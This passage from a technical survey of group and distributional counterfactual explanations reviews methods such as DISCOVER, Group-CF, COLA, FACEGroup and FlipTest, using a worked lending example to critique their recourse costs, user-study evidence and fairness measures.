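| DiCE | 80% | 0.324 | 18.41 | 7,235 |
| You and colleagues | 98% | 0.202 | 22.87 | 632 |

Across the six combinations of dataset and model, the distributional method's validity was between 91% and 100%. GLOBE-CE's validity fell to 4% in one case and DiCE's to 0.1% in another. Among the methods with validity above 80%, the distributional method always had the smallest distance between input distributions. It is the only one of the four methods that minimises this distance.

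Its step cost on HELOC was nearly seven times that of GLOBE-CE, which was designed to keep it low. A small distance between input distributions is not evidence of a small burden, because the distance compares populations, while step cost measures how much each person has to change. In the earlier example of a quarter turn, everyone had to move although the distribution stayed the same.

You and your colleagues checked whether people kept their positions relative to one another. On the cardiovascular data, the optimal transport plan between the old and new inputs mostly paired each person with their own counterfactual. The plan for the outputs did this much less clearly, so the order of predicted risk had changed. Someone who started with one of the highest predicted risks might not have ended with one.

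Another test used 100 people from the German credit data and a target distribution for customers with very low risk. The average predicted risk fell from 31.3% to 17.5%, while the distributions of features such as age and loan duration stayed close to the originals. In a related run, only the credit amount, age and duration could change, and the model predicted a lower risk for young people when they borrowed more. Many young people in the data had small loans and a high-risk label. You and colleagues attribute the label to age and think the model wrongly linked it to the small loans. Advising a young applicant to borrow more would be dubious, but a bank would want to know that its model works this way. You and colleagues say that only a distributional method can reveal such patterns, though a plain graph of predicted risk against loan size for young applicants would probably show this one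 too.

### Searching without gradients

To move the points, the algorithm needs the model's gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, because their output is constant within each box of the feature space and jumps at the edges. *DISCOVER* keeps the weighted sum, the confidence limits and the rule for η, but replaces the gradient step with a trial-and-error search.

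Once the pairs are fixed, the weighted sum is the total of one contribution per person, and the search uses these contributions to choose whose data to change. At each step, the method finds the k people with the largest contributions and generates candidate groups in which only those people's data change. It keeps the candidate with the lowest weighted sum. The unchanged group is also a candidate, so with η fixed a step can never increase the weighted sum.

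For the four applicants with a target total of 4, S is 4 short and contributes 16/4 = 4 to the squared output distance, while P, Q and R contribute 1 each. Because S contributes the most, the search begins with S when k = 1. The joint method of Carrizosa and colleagues drops S for the same reason when it is allowed to leave someone out.

*DISCOVER* draws changes from a cone around the direction that most reduces the sliced distance to the original data, because purely random changes would waste many attempts. It computes this direction without using the model. The direction points back towards the starting group, so progress towards the target must come from the random part of each change and from the selection afterwards. For categories such as housing status, the method gives each category a random vector, takes a step from the current category's vector, and picks a category whose vector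 is near the result. Since the vectors are random, chance determines which categories count as close.

The guide seems to help. Without it, the input distance rose from 0.096 to 0.161 on HELOC and from 0.053 to 0.091 on the cardiovascular data, while the output distance changed little. Changing more people at once often made the results worse. On the German credit data with XGBoost, a tree ensemble, the output distance was 0.003 with k = 3 and 0.081 with k = 20.

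The main test on tree ensembles used random forests, XGBoost and LightGBM, with 50 people per run. The original algorithm cannot run on these models.

| Method | COMPAS, input / output | HELOC, input / output | German credit, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | 0.017 / 0.499 | 0.001 / 0.518 | 0.003 / 0.668 |
| GLOBE-CE | 0.354 / 0.248 | 6.663 / 0.114 | 0.030 / 0.361 |
| DiCE | 0.067 / 0.238 | 0.070 / 0.232 | 0.012 / 0.364 |
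| *DISCOVER* | 0.059 / 0.141 | 0.051 / 0.160 | 0.012 / 0.229 |

According to the paper's text, the new method has the lowest output distance in every test on these models, but GLOBE-CE's was lower on HELOC. GLOBE-CE's input distance there was 130 times the new method's, so few users would prefer it. DiCE is more competitive, with input distances similar to the new method's. Its output distances are higher, although the 80% confidence intervals for output distance overlap on German credit.

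On models with gradients, neither solver was clearly better. On German credit, the original algorithm had the smaller input distance (0.021 against 0.047) and *DISCOVER* had a much smaller output distance (0.103 against 0.521). On HELOC, *DISCOVER* was closer on inputs and the original was closer on outputs. The search also slows as the group grows. With LightGBM on COMPAS, it took 35 seconds for 25 people and 499 seconds for 200.

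### Newcomers and individual decisions

Both solvers return a finite list of changed points, which provides no counterfactual for a customer outside the sample and no rule for computing one, whereas a learned map can be applied to any new customer. You et al. suggest using the methods of Kulinski and Inouye afterwards to describe how the original points differ from the changed ones. A simple map fitted in this way could be applied to new customers, but the confidence limits would not cover its results.

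Matching the target distribution also doesn't determine which applicant gets which total. Suppose the lender sets the target totals at 2, 4, 4 and 4, so three of the four applicants get a loan. At the first matching step, S has the lowest total and is paired with the 2. If the pairing stays the same and the outputs match the target perfectly, S rises from 0 to 2 and the lender still refuses the loan. The output distance is zero, and the method does not treat the refusal as a failure.

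This hardly matters to the retailer, because total revenue is the same whichever customer spends the £40, but it is the main question for applicants. For its tests, *DISCOVER* reports distances between distributions and the step cost, but not the share of people who would receive the decision they wanted.

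## What a reader can learn from a shared map

Refused applicants can use a shared map without understanding it. They enter their own data and get back one new value per feature, just as they would from an individual counterfactual. The people who need to read the map itself are those who deal with the whole group, such as a lender checking its own model or a lawyer arguing that every plaintiff faces the same rule. Using fewer parameters can make the common recourse easier to interpret, as Valero-Leal and colleagues argue, but the form of the advice matters at least as much.

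| Form of the advice | Numbers with 50 features | Advice to the four applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Shared shift | 50 | Add 2 to your income and 2 to your savings |
| Diagonal map (k = 2) | 100 | Close half the gap between your income and 4, and do the same for savings |
| Semidefinite map (k = 2) | 1,325 | Raise both income and savings by 2 minus a quarter of your current total |
| Transport plan | 40,000, for 200 people and 200 destinations | P goes to (3, 3), Q to (1, 3), R to (3, 1) and S to (2, 2) |

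One of the 15 datasets in the main experiments, from particle physics, has 50 features, so its semidefinite map contains 1,325 numbers, too many for anyone to take in. Valero-Leal and colleagues acknowledge that lay users would struggle with maps of this size. Limiting how many features may change, as Kulinski and Inouye's k-sparse maps do, would probably help more than using a smaller family of matrices.

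Even a short list of scale factors is easy to misread. The recommended change is g(x) − x. For income, the diagonal map multiplies the current value by 0.5 and adds 2, so the recommended change is 2 minus half the current income. This is an increase for anyone who earns less than 4, although the factor of 0.5 alone looks like advice to earn half as much. The shift b is the whole recommendation only for someone whose features are all zero, which in standardised data means someone who is average on every feature.

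A full matrix can also represent a simple map. The semidefinite map for the four applicants moves everyone in the same direction, by a distance that depends only on their total. With 50 features, a map that shifts and compresses the group only perpendicular to a straight boundary could be described with the model's 50 weights and two more numbers, one for the shift and one for the compression. Its matrix would still have 1,275 separate entries, and someone reading them one by one would miss the pattern. But the best semidefinite map does not always have this simple form.

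A transport plan is easy for each member to use, since they only need their own row. If the plan splits nobody, 200 of the 40,000 entries are non-zero. But the plan is a list of moves, and a reader has to work out what the moves have in common.

### The California housing example

Valero-Leal and colleagues use California housing data to show how one might summarise a full matrix. A model classes a group of houses as cheap, and a semidefinite map moves them into the expensive class. (Each row of the dataset actually describes a small census district, not a house.) The data has eight features, so the map has 44 parameters.

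They summarise the map with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run between variables and each variable has a formula based on the variables that point to it. The network has 17 variables: the eight original values, the eight counterfactual values and the distortion limit K. The published diagram includes only the four features that change most. In it, latitude and longitude both affect each other's counterfactual values, while counterfactual median income depends mainly on original median income. The formula for the average counterfactual latitude is

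new latitude = −0.8 − 0.27 × longitude + 0.83 × latitude + 0.15 × K

where latitude and longitude are in standard deviations from their averages. Valero-Leal and colleagues interpret −0.8 as a notable push to the south, which a looser limit almost cancels at K = 5. Strictly, −0.8 is the value at K = 0, and K is never below 1. At K = 1.01, a district at the average latitude and longitude would move south by 0.65 standard deviations, or about 150 kilometres. At K = 5, it would move about 12 kilometres.

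No house owner can follow this advice, but the model's owner can learn from it that the model predicts higher prices further south when the other features stay the same. Usable recourse would require fixing latitude and longitude, which a few linear constraints could do while keeping the problem convex.

But a semidefinite map that fixes a feature cannot use it when recommending changes to the others, because the map's matrix is symmetric. If the new latitude depends only on the old latitude, no other feature's new value can depend on latitude. Two districts that differ only in location would then get identical advice, even if one needed a much larger change. Similarly, if the four applicants could not change their savings, a semidefinite map would have to ignore savings when recommending an income. Even with no limit on distortion, its mean squared cost would be at least 11.25, compared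 with 7 for individual advice.

The network is also less accurate than the map it summarises. For any one value of K, the map gives an exact linear formula for the new latitude. The network replaces these formulas with a single formula in which K changes only the constant term. At K = 1.01, the matrix has to be almost the identity, so the coefficient of latitude must be between 0.99 and 1.01 and that of longitude between −0.01 and 0.01. The network's coefficients, 0.83 and −0.27, are far outside these ranges, so they are at best a compromise between the maps for different values of K.

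### What the arrows mean

Valero-Leal and colleagues find the arrows with the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two are statistically independent given some of the others. It then works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can. The researchers also ban arrows from counterfactual to original values, between counterfactual values, and from K to original values. They conclude that the arrows have "a certain causal sense" and are not merely associations.

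This is reasonable for the arrows from original to counterfactual values. The map computes the new latitude from the old latitude and longitude, so a different longitude would produce a different recommendation. But the ban fixed the direction of these arrows in advance, and they describe only how the map works. They do not show that moving a district or raising its median income would change its house prices.

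Arrows between the original features could in principle describe causes in the world. One seems to run from average occupancy to median income, since Valero-Leal and colleagues report that occupancy affects counterfactual income through an intermediate path. Readers can treat the PC algorithm's arrows as causal only if certain assumptions hold, including that no unmeasured factor affects two of the variables. This assumption is hard to believe for Californian districts, where distance from well-paid jobs, for example, could affect both income and how many people share a home.

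Another problem is that the group includes only districts that the model classes as cheap. A district with high incomes can be in this group only if something else, such as being far north, lowers its predicted price. Income and latitude could therefore be related within the group even if they were unrelated across the state, and the algorithm might draw an arrow between them.

### User tests with repeated advice

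The best direct evidence on how people understand group explanations comes from work that began with focus groups of dairy farmers. They discussed a model that predicts mastitis, an inflammation of the udder. The farmers expected to see warnings for several similar cows at once, and thought a common explanation would tell them more about illness in the herd. In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into an algorithm, Group-CF, and tested its explanations on members of the public. A conference version followed, *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (Warren, Delaney and colleagues, 2024).

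Group-CF takes five similar people with the same prediction and computes counterfactuals for each. It finds the two features that these counterfactuals change most often, tries pairs of values from real people in the target class, and keeps the pair that changes the prediction for the most members of the group. For example, an explanation might be that Tom, Mary and Joe would each have earned over $50,000 if they had worked 50 hours a week. They share this target value but would need different increases to reach it. Tom, who works 43 hours, would add 7, and Joe, who works 22, would add 28.

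In the experiment, 207 people recruited online guessed whether individuals from US census data earned more than $50,000. For the first 40 individuals, they saw the model's prediction and a counterfactual explanation after each guess. They then guessed for another 40 without feedback. One condition used individual counterfactuals, another used group counterfactuals, and a third added a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. Every explanation changed exactly two features. Participants also rated their confidence in each of the last 40 guesses and, at the end, their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the system.

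| Measure | Individual (68 people) | Group (70 people) | Group with hint (69 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the test phase | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Gain over the training phase, in percentage points | 1.9 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction, sum of eight ratings | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust, sum of eight ratings | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

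People who saw group counterfactuals scored only 2.3 percentage points higher than those who saw individual ones, which is less than one question in 40 and about a quarter of a standard deviation. The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.84), and the gain from training to testing did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.20). Accuracy across all participants rose from 79.5% to 82.9%, with a partial eta-squared of 0.11, which is usually considered a medium effect. But every condition included explanations and correct answers, so practice and feedback could explain this gain.

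Warren and colleagues nevertheless report "modest but definite improvements" from group counterfactuals. They rely on a test of whether the three conditions tend to rank in the predicted order, with individual explanations lowest and the hint highest. This trend was significant for all four measures. However, the test treats questions, not people, as independent, so a few unusually trusting people who happened to be in the hint condition could raise all eight trust ratings at once. The overall averages follow the predicted order only for trust, and group counterfactuals without the hint scored slightly below individual ones on confidence and satisfaction.

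The strongest sign of a benefit is that participants reported higher satisfaction when they had the hint. The paper reports the same statistic for satisfaction as for confidence, probably by mistake, but its averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.06 for satisfaction.

Warren and colleagues suggest that a ceiling effect may have hidden larger benefits, because people already got about 80% right during training. They also found that accuracy was higher for sets of similar people whose members were shown close together, especially with the hint (a correlation of −0.69 between spacing and accuracy). They recommend showing such cases in an unbroken sequence. The advice is sensible, but with only eight sets, a correlation of this size isn't statistically significant.

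Little of this carries over to matrix-valued maps. Participants saw the same two target values several times, which was meant to help them notice a pattern. A full matrix generally gives each person different target values and different changes, and it may change every feature, so its recommendations would look more like those in the individual condition than those in the group condition. A shared shift repeats the size of the change instead of the target. That might be just as easy to notice, but the experiment did not test it. The hint could work with any group method, since it only tells people that the cases belong together. Participants did not have to read a formula or follow the advice.

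### Students at risk of dropping out

In *Group Counterfactual Explanations*, Buñay-Guisñan, Cano and colleagues (2025) adapted Group-CF to online education, using records of students' clicks on course materials at the Open University in the UK. They expected active and inactive students to need different advice, so they clustered the students by how active they were, then looked for a counterfactual for each cluster.

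Buñay-Guisñan and colleagues report that group counterfactuals could "recover" 99.3% of the students at risk of failing, in less time than individual counterfactuals would take. "Recover" here means that the model's prediction changed, not that any student passed. A student who clicked on more pages without reading them might get a better prediction but learn nothing. The researchers leave it to future work to turn the counterfactuals into actions for teachers.

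The group counterfactuals changed more features than individual ones, but by smaller amounts. Buñay-Guisñan and colleagues think this would make them easier to apply, which may be right if the changes are things like spending slightly more time on several activities. But the advice is longer, so it loses some of the simplicity of the two-feature explanations in the user study.

### Removing unnecessary changes

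Another way to make advice easier to read is to shorten it afterwards. You, Bian and Cao (2024), in *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, propose a method called COLA, which takes the output of any counterfactual method and looks for changes to drop. It works as follows:

1. Compute an optimal transport plan between the original people and the counterfactuals. This pairs each person with one or more nearby counterfactuals, even if the original method did not record who should go where.
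2. For each person and feature, compute a Shapley value, which measures how much that feature contributes to the difference between the model's outputs for the person and for the paired counterfactual.
3. Turn the sizes of these values into probabilities, and use them to draw a fixed number of changes to keep.
4. For each change kept, copy the new value from the person's counterfactual, or from a weighted average if there are several. Leave everything else as it was.

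The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among cooperating players. Here it is the average effect of changing one feature from its current value to the recommended one, taken over all combinations of the other features. Suppose a method tells applicant S, who starts with income and savings of (0, 0), to go to (4, 1), and the model outputs 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. The lender accepts S at an income of 4 and refuses S at an income of 0, whether savings are 0 or 1. Income therefore has a Shapley value of 1 and savings have a value of 0, so COLA would keep the change in income and drop the change in savings, sending S to (4, 0).

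If the advice were (2, 2) instead, S would need both changes. Each feature would get half the credit, so if only one change were allowed, COLA would pick one at random and the lender would refuse S. Shapley values show which changes matter, but not whether the changes COLA keeps are enough for approval.

You and colleagues tested COLA on four datasets with 12 types of model and five counterfactual methods, including GLOBE-CE and the distributional method that You and Cao had helped to develop. COLA achieved the full effect of the original counterfactuals with 26% to 45% of their changes. This left an average of 3.1 of 9 features changed on the German credit data and 7.7 of 23 on HELOC. COLA needed 13% to 25% of the changes to achieve 80% of the effect, but when the output is a yes-or-no decision and everyone should get a yes, one person in five is still refused at that level.

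How people were paired with counterfactuals mattered a great deal. When You and colleagues paired them at random, or gave every pair equal weight, no variant reached the full effect on any dataset. In a smaller test on German credit, COLA came close to the proven optimum when it started from DiCE's counterfactuals, but a gap remained when it started from nearest neighbours in the data.

COLA shortens each person's advice but can make the group's advice harder to describe. If it were applied to a shared map, it might keep only the income change for one applicant and only the savings change for a similar applicant, partly because its selection is random. The result would no longer follow the map's formula or its distortion limit. COLA is therefore better suited to lists of individual advice than to a shared rule.

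The method also has a causal interpretation, which is easy to overstate. You et al. prove that their values measure the effect of an intervention, but the intervention is on the model's inputs. In their ethics statement, they warn readers not to interpret the results as causal effects. The same distinction applies to the arrows in the housing example.

### Functions without a short rule

We can use a function to advise newcomers even if it has no readable formula. Two methods from early 2026 do this in very different ways.

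The nearest-box method of *Counterfactual Maps* gives each person simple advice. It finds the nearest box in the target class, leaves alone every feature already within the box's range, and moves each of the others to the nearest edge. For the lender that required at least 2 of both income and savings, there would be just one box, and the whole map would be "raise any feature below 2 up to 2". With a large tree ensemble, however, a reader could understand the rule for one box but not the map as a whole. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees, and under Euclidean distance the borders between the areas served by different boxes can be curved.

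The method finds the nearest box quickly by grouping nearby boxes inside larger ones and skipping any group whose closest possible point is further away than the best box found so far. Skipping these groups can't miss a nearer box, so the answer is provably optimal. In tests on random forests of 100 trees, preparing the index took between 0.2 seconds and about nine minutes, depending on the dataset. Each answer then took 1 to 45 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.6 to 43 seconds for OCEAN, an earlier exact method that solves a new optimisation problem each time. DiCE's counterfactuals were up to 4.8 times as far away as the optimum.

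*PAR* (Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) instead trains a neural network to produce recourse. Among the profiles that the model accepts and the person could feasibly reach, it looks for the one most typical of accepted people, not the one closest to the person. It divides continuous features into ranges, so the advice might give an income bracket instead of an exact income.

The network receives the features the person cannot change, a score for how typical the person already is of accepted people, and a summary of how far away and how typical the nearest accepted examples are. It does not receive the person's changeable features directly, so a reader cannot trace how current savings, for example, affect the recommended income. A short search then removes unnecessary changes or tries to repair advice that the model would still reject. On the three datasets, this search raised validity from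 86–95% to 98–100% and increased the median time per person from about 0.1 or 0.2 seconds to just over 1 second.

Reaching a more typical profile can require larger changes. On the German credit data, PAR with the search changed an average of 3.6 features, while LiCE, an optimisation method that also looks for plausible counterfactuals, changed 1.2. On another credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, PAR reached 99% validity and LiCE only 6%. These comparisons are rough because Sabu and colleagues evaluated PAR with a model trained on the binned data and the other methods with one trained on the original data.

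With the box method, an auditor can verify that no closer counterfactual exists. With PAR, they can confirm that the model accepts the suggested profile, but not that it is the most typical one within reach. If an applicant cannot change jobs, the box method can give that change a prohibitive penalty for that applicant and search the same index again. PAR needs a newly trained generator for each set of unchangeable features, though it can train on artificial examples instead of the original data.

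## Fairness within and between groups

A group method can be fair in one sense and unfair in another. It may give similar people similar advice and still leave one of them with four times the burden of the others. It may also equalise burdens between individuals, or between demographic groups such as women and men, by making some people's advice more demanding than necessary.

### Similar people, similar advice

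In 2012, Dwork and colleagues gave a formal version of the principle that a model should treat similar people alike. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, state it as a Lipschitz condition:

difference between f(x) and f(y) ≤ L × difference between x and y

Here x and y are two people, f is the model and L is a constant. The upper limit in the bi-Lipschitz constraint has the same form, with the counterfactual g(x) in place of the model's output. The lower limit has no equivalent in individual fairness, because treating two people the same never violates that principle.

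The constraint limits the distance between two people's destinations, but the advice they follow is the change, g(x) − x. The earlier flip with K = k = 1 preserves every distance, yet P has to add 1 to each feature and S has to add 3. P and S start 1.41 apart, and their recommended changes differ by twice that, 2.83. For an affine map, limiting the largest singular value of A − I would directly limit how much the advice can differ between two people, relative to the distance between them. This value is 0 for a shared shift, 0.5 for the learned map with k = 2, 1 for the independent solution and 2 for the flip.

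The condition also depends on how one measures similarity. Popoola and Sheppard note that the measure has to reflect which differences between people are relevant. If the measure includes sex, a woman and a man with identical finances are some distance apart, so the condition allows their advice to differ.

### Who bears the cost

The next table compares the squared costs for the four applicants under the independent solution, the semidefinite learned map and the shared shift.

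| Applicant | Independent solution | Learned map (k = 2) | Shared shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Q | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |
| R | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |
| S | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Highest cost divided by lowest | 4 | 1.8 | 1 |

The burdens become more equal from left to right only because they increase for P, Q and R. No one's burden decreases, yet a fairness measure based only on the gap between people's burdens would rank the shared shift first.

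The extra effort gives P, Q and R a margin above the lender's requirement. They finish with a total of 5 under the learned map and 6 under the shared shift, so they would still qualify if the lender raised its requirement from 4 to 5. S finishes at exactly 4 and would not qualify, so equal burdens leave the applicants with unequal security.

A common rule can still be worth using when people object to arbitrary differences, even if it raises the total cost. Plaintiffs in a mass claim might accept a less favourable rule if they could check that everyone had received the same terms. The increase can also be small. For the lender that accepts either high income or high savings, giving two nearly identical applicants the same advice raised their total squared cost by only 3.5%.

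This defence is weaker for the four applicants because their unequal costs are not arbitrary. S has a higher cost only because S starts further from the boundary, and the lender could easily justify that difference.

### Neighbours in different groups

A limit on distortion applies only within a group, so it matters who draws the group boundaries and where. Suppose the lender puts refused applicants with a total below 1 in one group and the rest in another, and gives each group its own shared shift. Two new applicants have the same income, 0.5, but one has savings of 0.45 and the other 0.55.

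The first applicant joins S, whose group needs a shift of (2, 2). The second joins P, Q and R, whose group now needs a shift of (1.475, 1.475). The squared lengths of these shifts are 8 and 4.35, whereas with individual advice they would have been 4.65 and 4.35 for the two applicants. The applicants start 0.1 apart and finish 0.68 apart, even though each group's map preserves the distances between its own members.

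Any method that clusters people and then fits a map to each cluster can have this problem. Valero-Leal and colleagues fitted maps to 300 clusters and measured distortion only between members of the same cluster. A fuller test would also compare neighbours on either side of a cluster's edge.

### Separate maps for protected groups

An auditor could look for unequal burdens by fitting the same kind of map, with the same limits, to women and men separately and comparing the transport costs. Suppose P and S are women, and Q and R are men.

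| Method | Mean cost for women | Mean cost for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent solution | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Separate learned maps (k = 2) | 6.25 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Separate shared shifts | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| One learned map for all four (k = 2) | 6.25 | 4.5 | 1.75 |
| One shared shift for all four | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The lender's rule is the same in every row, but the gap ranges from 0 to 6. Separate maps widen the gap because the two women have different shortfalls, so the map that gets S accepted pushes P past the boundary. A common map narrows it by raising the men's costs. An auditor who reported only the costs of the maps could therefore overstate or hide the disparity. The independent costs are a better starting point, and any difference from them comes from the restrictions on the map.

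Separate maps are also less suitable for giving advice than for auditing. Under the separate shifts, a woman at (1, 1) would have to add 2 to each feature, while a man with the same data would have to add 1. Popoola and Sheppard propose that, for people with the same relevant features, explanations should not depend on the protected attribute, a condition that separate maps generally violate. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, compute counterfactuals that should not differ significantly between protected groups. They are concerned that different advice can put a group at a disadvantage, because some recommendations are easier to follow than others.

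### FACEGroup

In *FACEGroup*, Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) measure group burdens using only changes they consider feasible. They build a network from the people in a dataset. An arrow leads from one person to another if the change between their profiles is small and breaks no rule, such as the rule that age cannot fall. A refused person can aim for any accepted person's profile that they can reach by following the arrows, possibly through several intermediate profiles. If no arrows connect two parts of the network, the method treats them as separate subgroups.

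The method then picks a few accepted profiles to serve as shared counterfactuals. It can either cover as many people as possible within a cost limit, or cover a required share of the group while keeping the highest individual cost as low as possible. Fragkathoulas and colleagues compare groups on several measures:

- k₀ is the smallest number of profiles that covers everyone.
- d₀ is the smallest cost limit within which everyone has a profile.
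- kAUC summarises how coverage grows as the cost limit rises, for a fixed number of profiles.
- dAUC summarises how coverage grows with the number of profiles, for a fixed cost limit.
- cAUC summarises the cost of reaching a fixed coverage over a range of numbers of profiles.

The last three are areas under curves, so they do not depend on a single choice of limit. By contrast, d₀ depends only on the worst-off person. If the four openings from the earlier example are the accepted profiles and every change is feasible, d₀ is 2.83 for the women (P and S) and 1.41 for the men. The women's figure is S's distance, so P could move closer to or further from the boundary without changing it.

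The main audit uses the Adult income data and a tree ensemble, with Euclidean distance as the cost.

| Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles needed to cover everyone (k₀) | 9 | 12 |
| Distance needed to cover everyone (d₀) | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| Highest coverage with one profile | 63% | 66% |
| Highest coverage with five profiles | 94% | 97% |
| Distance needed to cover half the group | 0.22 | 0.20 |
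| Distance needed to cover three quarters | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Area-based cost of full coverage (cAUC) | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Fragkathoulas and colleagues conclude that men are at a systemic disadvantage in reaching full coverage at low cost. But coverage is almost equal in the two groups until only the last few people remain uncovered. Adding people to a group can never lower k₀ or d₀ if the available profiles stay the same. The published coverage percentages are consistent with groups of 65 women and more than 400 men, so the difference in size might explain much of the result.

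The same caution applies to the subgroups. Black women had the highest d₀ among women, at 0.93, compared with 0.49 for Asian and Pacific Islander women. Black men had the highest among men, at 1.04, compared with 0.78 for Asian and Pacific Islander men. Fragkathoulas and colleagues rightly warn that a group average can hide such differences. However, they also report that the largest subgroups had the highest burdens, which is expected because the measures rise with group size.

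The figures for full coverage are not entirely consistent either. Another set of results gives the distance needed as 0.55 for women and 1.40 for men. By definition, d₀ should be the lowest possible distance, so the women's figure should not be below it. One possible reason is that Fragkathoulas and colleagues computed d₀ with only the minimum number of profiles.

A more serious limitation is that the audit leaves out people with no feasible counterfactual, who have the worst recourse of all. If a model gave half of one group no way to be accepted, k₀ and d₀ would describe only the other half.

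The method also counts how often each feature changes. For nearly every subgroup, the counterfactuals often required a higher age. Counterfactuals for women often changed relationship status, while those for men rarely did and relied more on education and occupation. This pattern is useful to an auditor who wants to know how the model treats women and men, even though a lender could not reasonably advise someone to marry.

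On the Adult data, 21 profiles from FACEGroup gave everyone in the test a feasible route. Two older methods, AReS and GLOBE-CE, did so for only 16% and 0.24% of people. When Fragkathoulas and colleagues kept only the limit on step length, those figures rose to 52% for AReS and 85% for GLOBE-CE. FACEGroup's 100% is unsurprising because it chooses its profiles from the same network that defines feasibility. The other methods' low scores are more informative because they show how much advice breaks basic rules when a method does not enforce them.

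### Equal effectiveness and equal choice

Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, try to make the advice itself fair. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to write a list of up to five changes. Each change adds fixed amounts to some features, so it is a shared shift. Each person then takes the closest change on the list that works for them. The rewards use measures from FACTS, an earlier auditing method:

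- Individual effectiveness is the share of people for whom at least one change on the list works.
- Group effectiveness is the largest share for whom any single change works.
- Equal choice of recourse means that both protected groups have the same number of effective changes. In the experiments, a change had to work for more than 60% of people to count as effective.

The first two measures should be about equal in both groups. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe individual fairness as giving similar people similar counterfactuals. Individual effectiveness counts the people who have a change that works, even if two nearly identical people get different changes, so it doesn't measure this kind of fairness.

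Equal choice can also make people worse off. Suppose the list for the four applicants contains (1, 1) and (2, 2), and P and S are again the women. Everyone has a change that works, so individual effectiveness is 100% for both sexes. But (1, 1) works for both men and only one of the women, so the men have two effective changes and the women have one. Any change that works for both women must raise the total by at least 4, so it also works for both men. The lender can therefore equalise choice only by removing (1, 1), which leaves everyone with (2, 2), a change with a squared length of 8. The reward penalises long changes, which discourages this outcome, but the search does not meet its goal until both sexes have the same number of choices.

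Ezzeddine and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data, a criminal justice dataset called SSL and a dataset on Alzheimer's disease. The table shows the success rates for the two protected groups, which are defined by race in the Adult data and by gender in the other two datasets.

| Objective | Adult | SSL | Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effectiveness | 100% / 100% | 98% / 94% | 87% / 83% |
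| Group effectiveness | 100% / 100% | 98% / 94% | 76% / 79% |
| Equal choice | 97.5% / 98.5% | 98% / 92% | 61.6% / 61.1% |
| Hybrid (individual effectiveness and equal choice) | 99% / 100% | 98% / 92% | 85% / 86% |

The gap between protected groups never exceeded 6 percentage points on a whole dataset, but it reached 11.1 points in one cluster of the Alzheimer's data, above the researchers' limit of 10. Both groups had the same number of effective changes in every test of equal choice. However, Ezzeddine and colleagues had first trained the models to give similar decisions to both groups, so that fair explanations would not disguise an unfair model. This is a sensible precaution, but the tests therefore do not show how the method performs on a model that treats the groups very differently.

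Ezzeddine and colleagues also divided each dataset into three clusters and wrote a separate list of changes for each. On the Alzheimer's data, the clusters had three, two and three effective changes, compared with three for the whole dataset. They count this as eight options, but each person receives only their own cluster's list, so nobody has more than three. Similar people on either side of a cluster boundary can also receive different lists.

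The paper concludes that fairness constraints do not necessarily make counterfactuals worse. This fits the Adult data, where the average distance was 0.081 with the hybrid objective and about 0.072 with individual effectiveness alone. The difference was larger on SSL, where the distances for the two groups were 0.280 and 0.264 with the hybrid objective and 0.093 and 0.136 with individual effectiveness alone. NiCE, an existing method that treats each person separately, achieved 0.051 and 0.101.

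The success rates are also less certain than they look, because a later table puts individual effectiveness on SSL at about 92% for both groups, which is lower than the rate for the whole dataset and for every cluster.

Some of the advice would not help anyone. On the Alzheimer's data, the changeable features include a cognitive test score and the ability to carry out daily activities. These are mostly signs of the disease, so a better score could change the prediction without making the person healthier.

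### FlipTest

FlipTest, which Black and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead uses a transport map to match one protected group to another, such as women to men, and checks whether the model's decision changes. As De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes (2021) describe in *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications*, the map T gives each woman x a male counterpart T(x), and the flip set contains the women whose decision differs from their counterpart's. An auditor can divide it into women who do worse than their counterparts and women who do better. A transparency report then ranks the features associated with the difference in treatment.

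A recourse map has to move people to where the model accepts them. FlipTest instead maps women onto the men's data, which does not depend on the model, so a refused woman may well be matched with a refused man. Its map is not meant as advice.

Suppose three women have incomes and savings of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and three men have (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The optimal map adds 1 to each woman's income and savings. The lender refuses the woman at (1, 1) and accepts her counterpart at (2, 2), so she is in the flip set. But the lender does not use sex in its decisions. The flip occurs because the men have more money, and FlipTest alone cannot determine whether the lender should correct for that difference.

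The balance of flips is the same for every map. Since the women's counterparts have the same distribution as the men,

share of women who do worse − share of women who do better = men's acceptance rate − women's acceptance rate

In the example, this is ⅓ − 0 = 1 − ⅔. The map determines which women flip, and how many flips in opposite directions cancel out. An auditor who needs only the difference in acceptance rates does not need a map.

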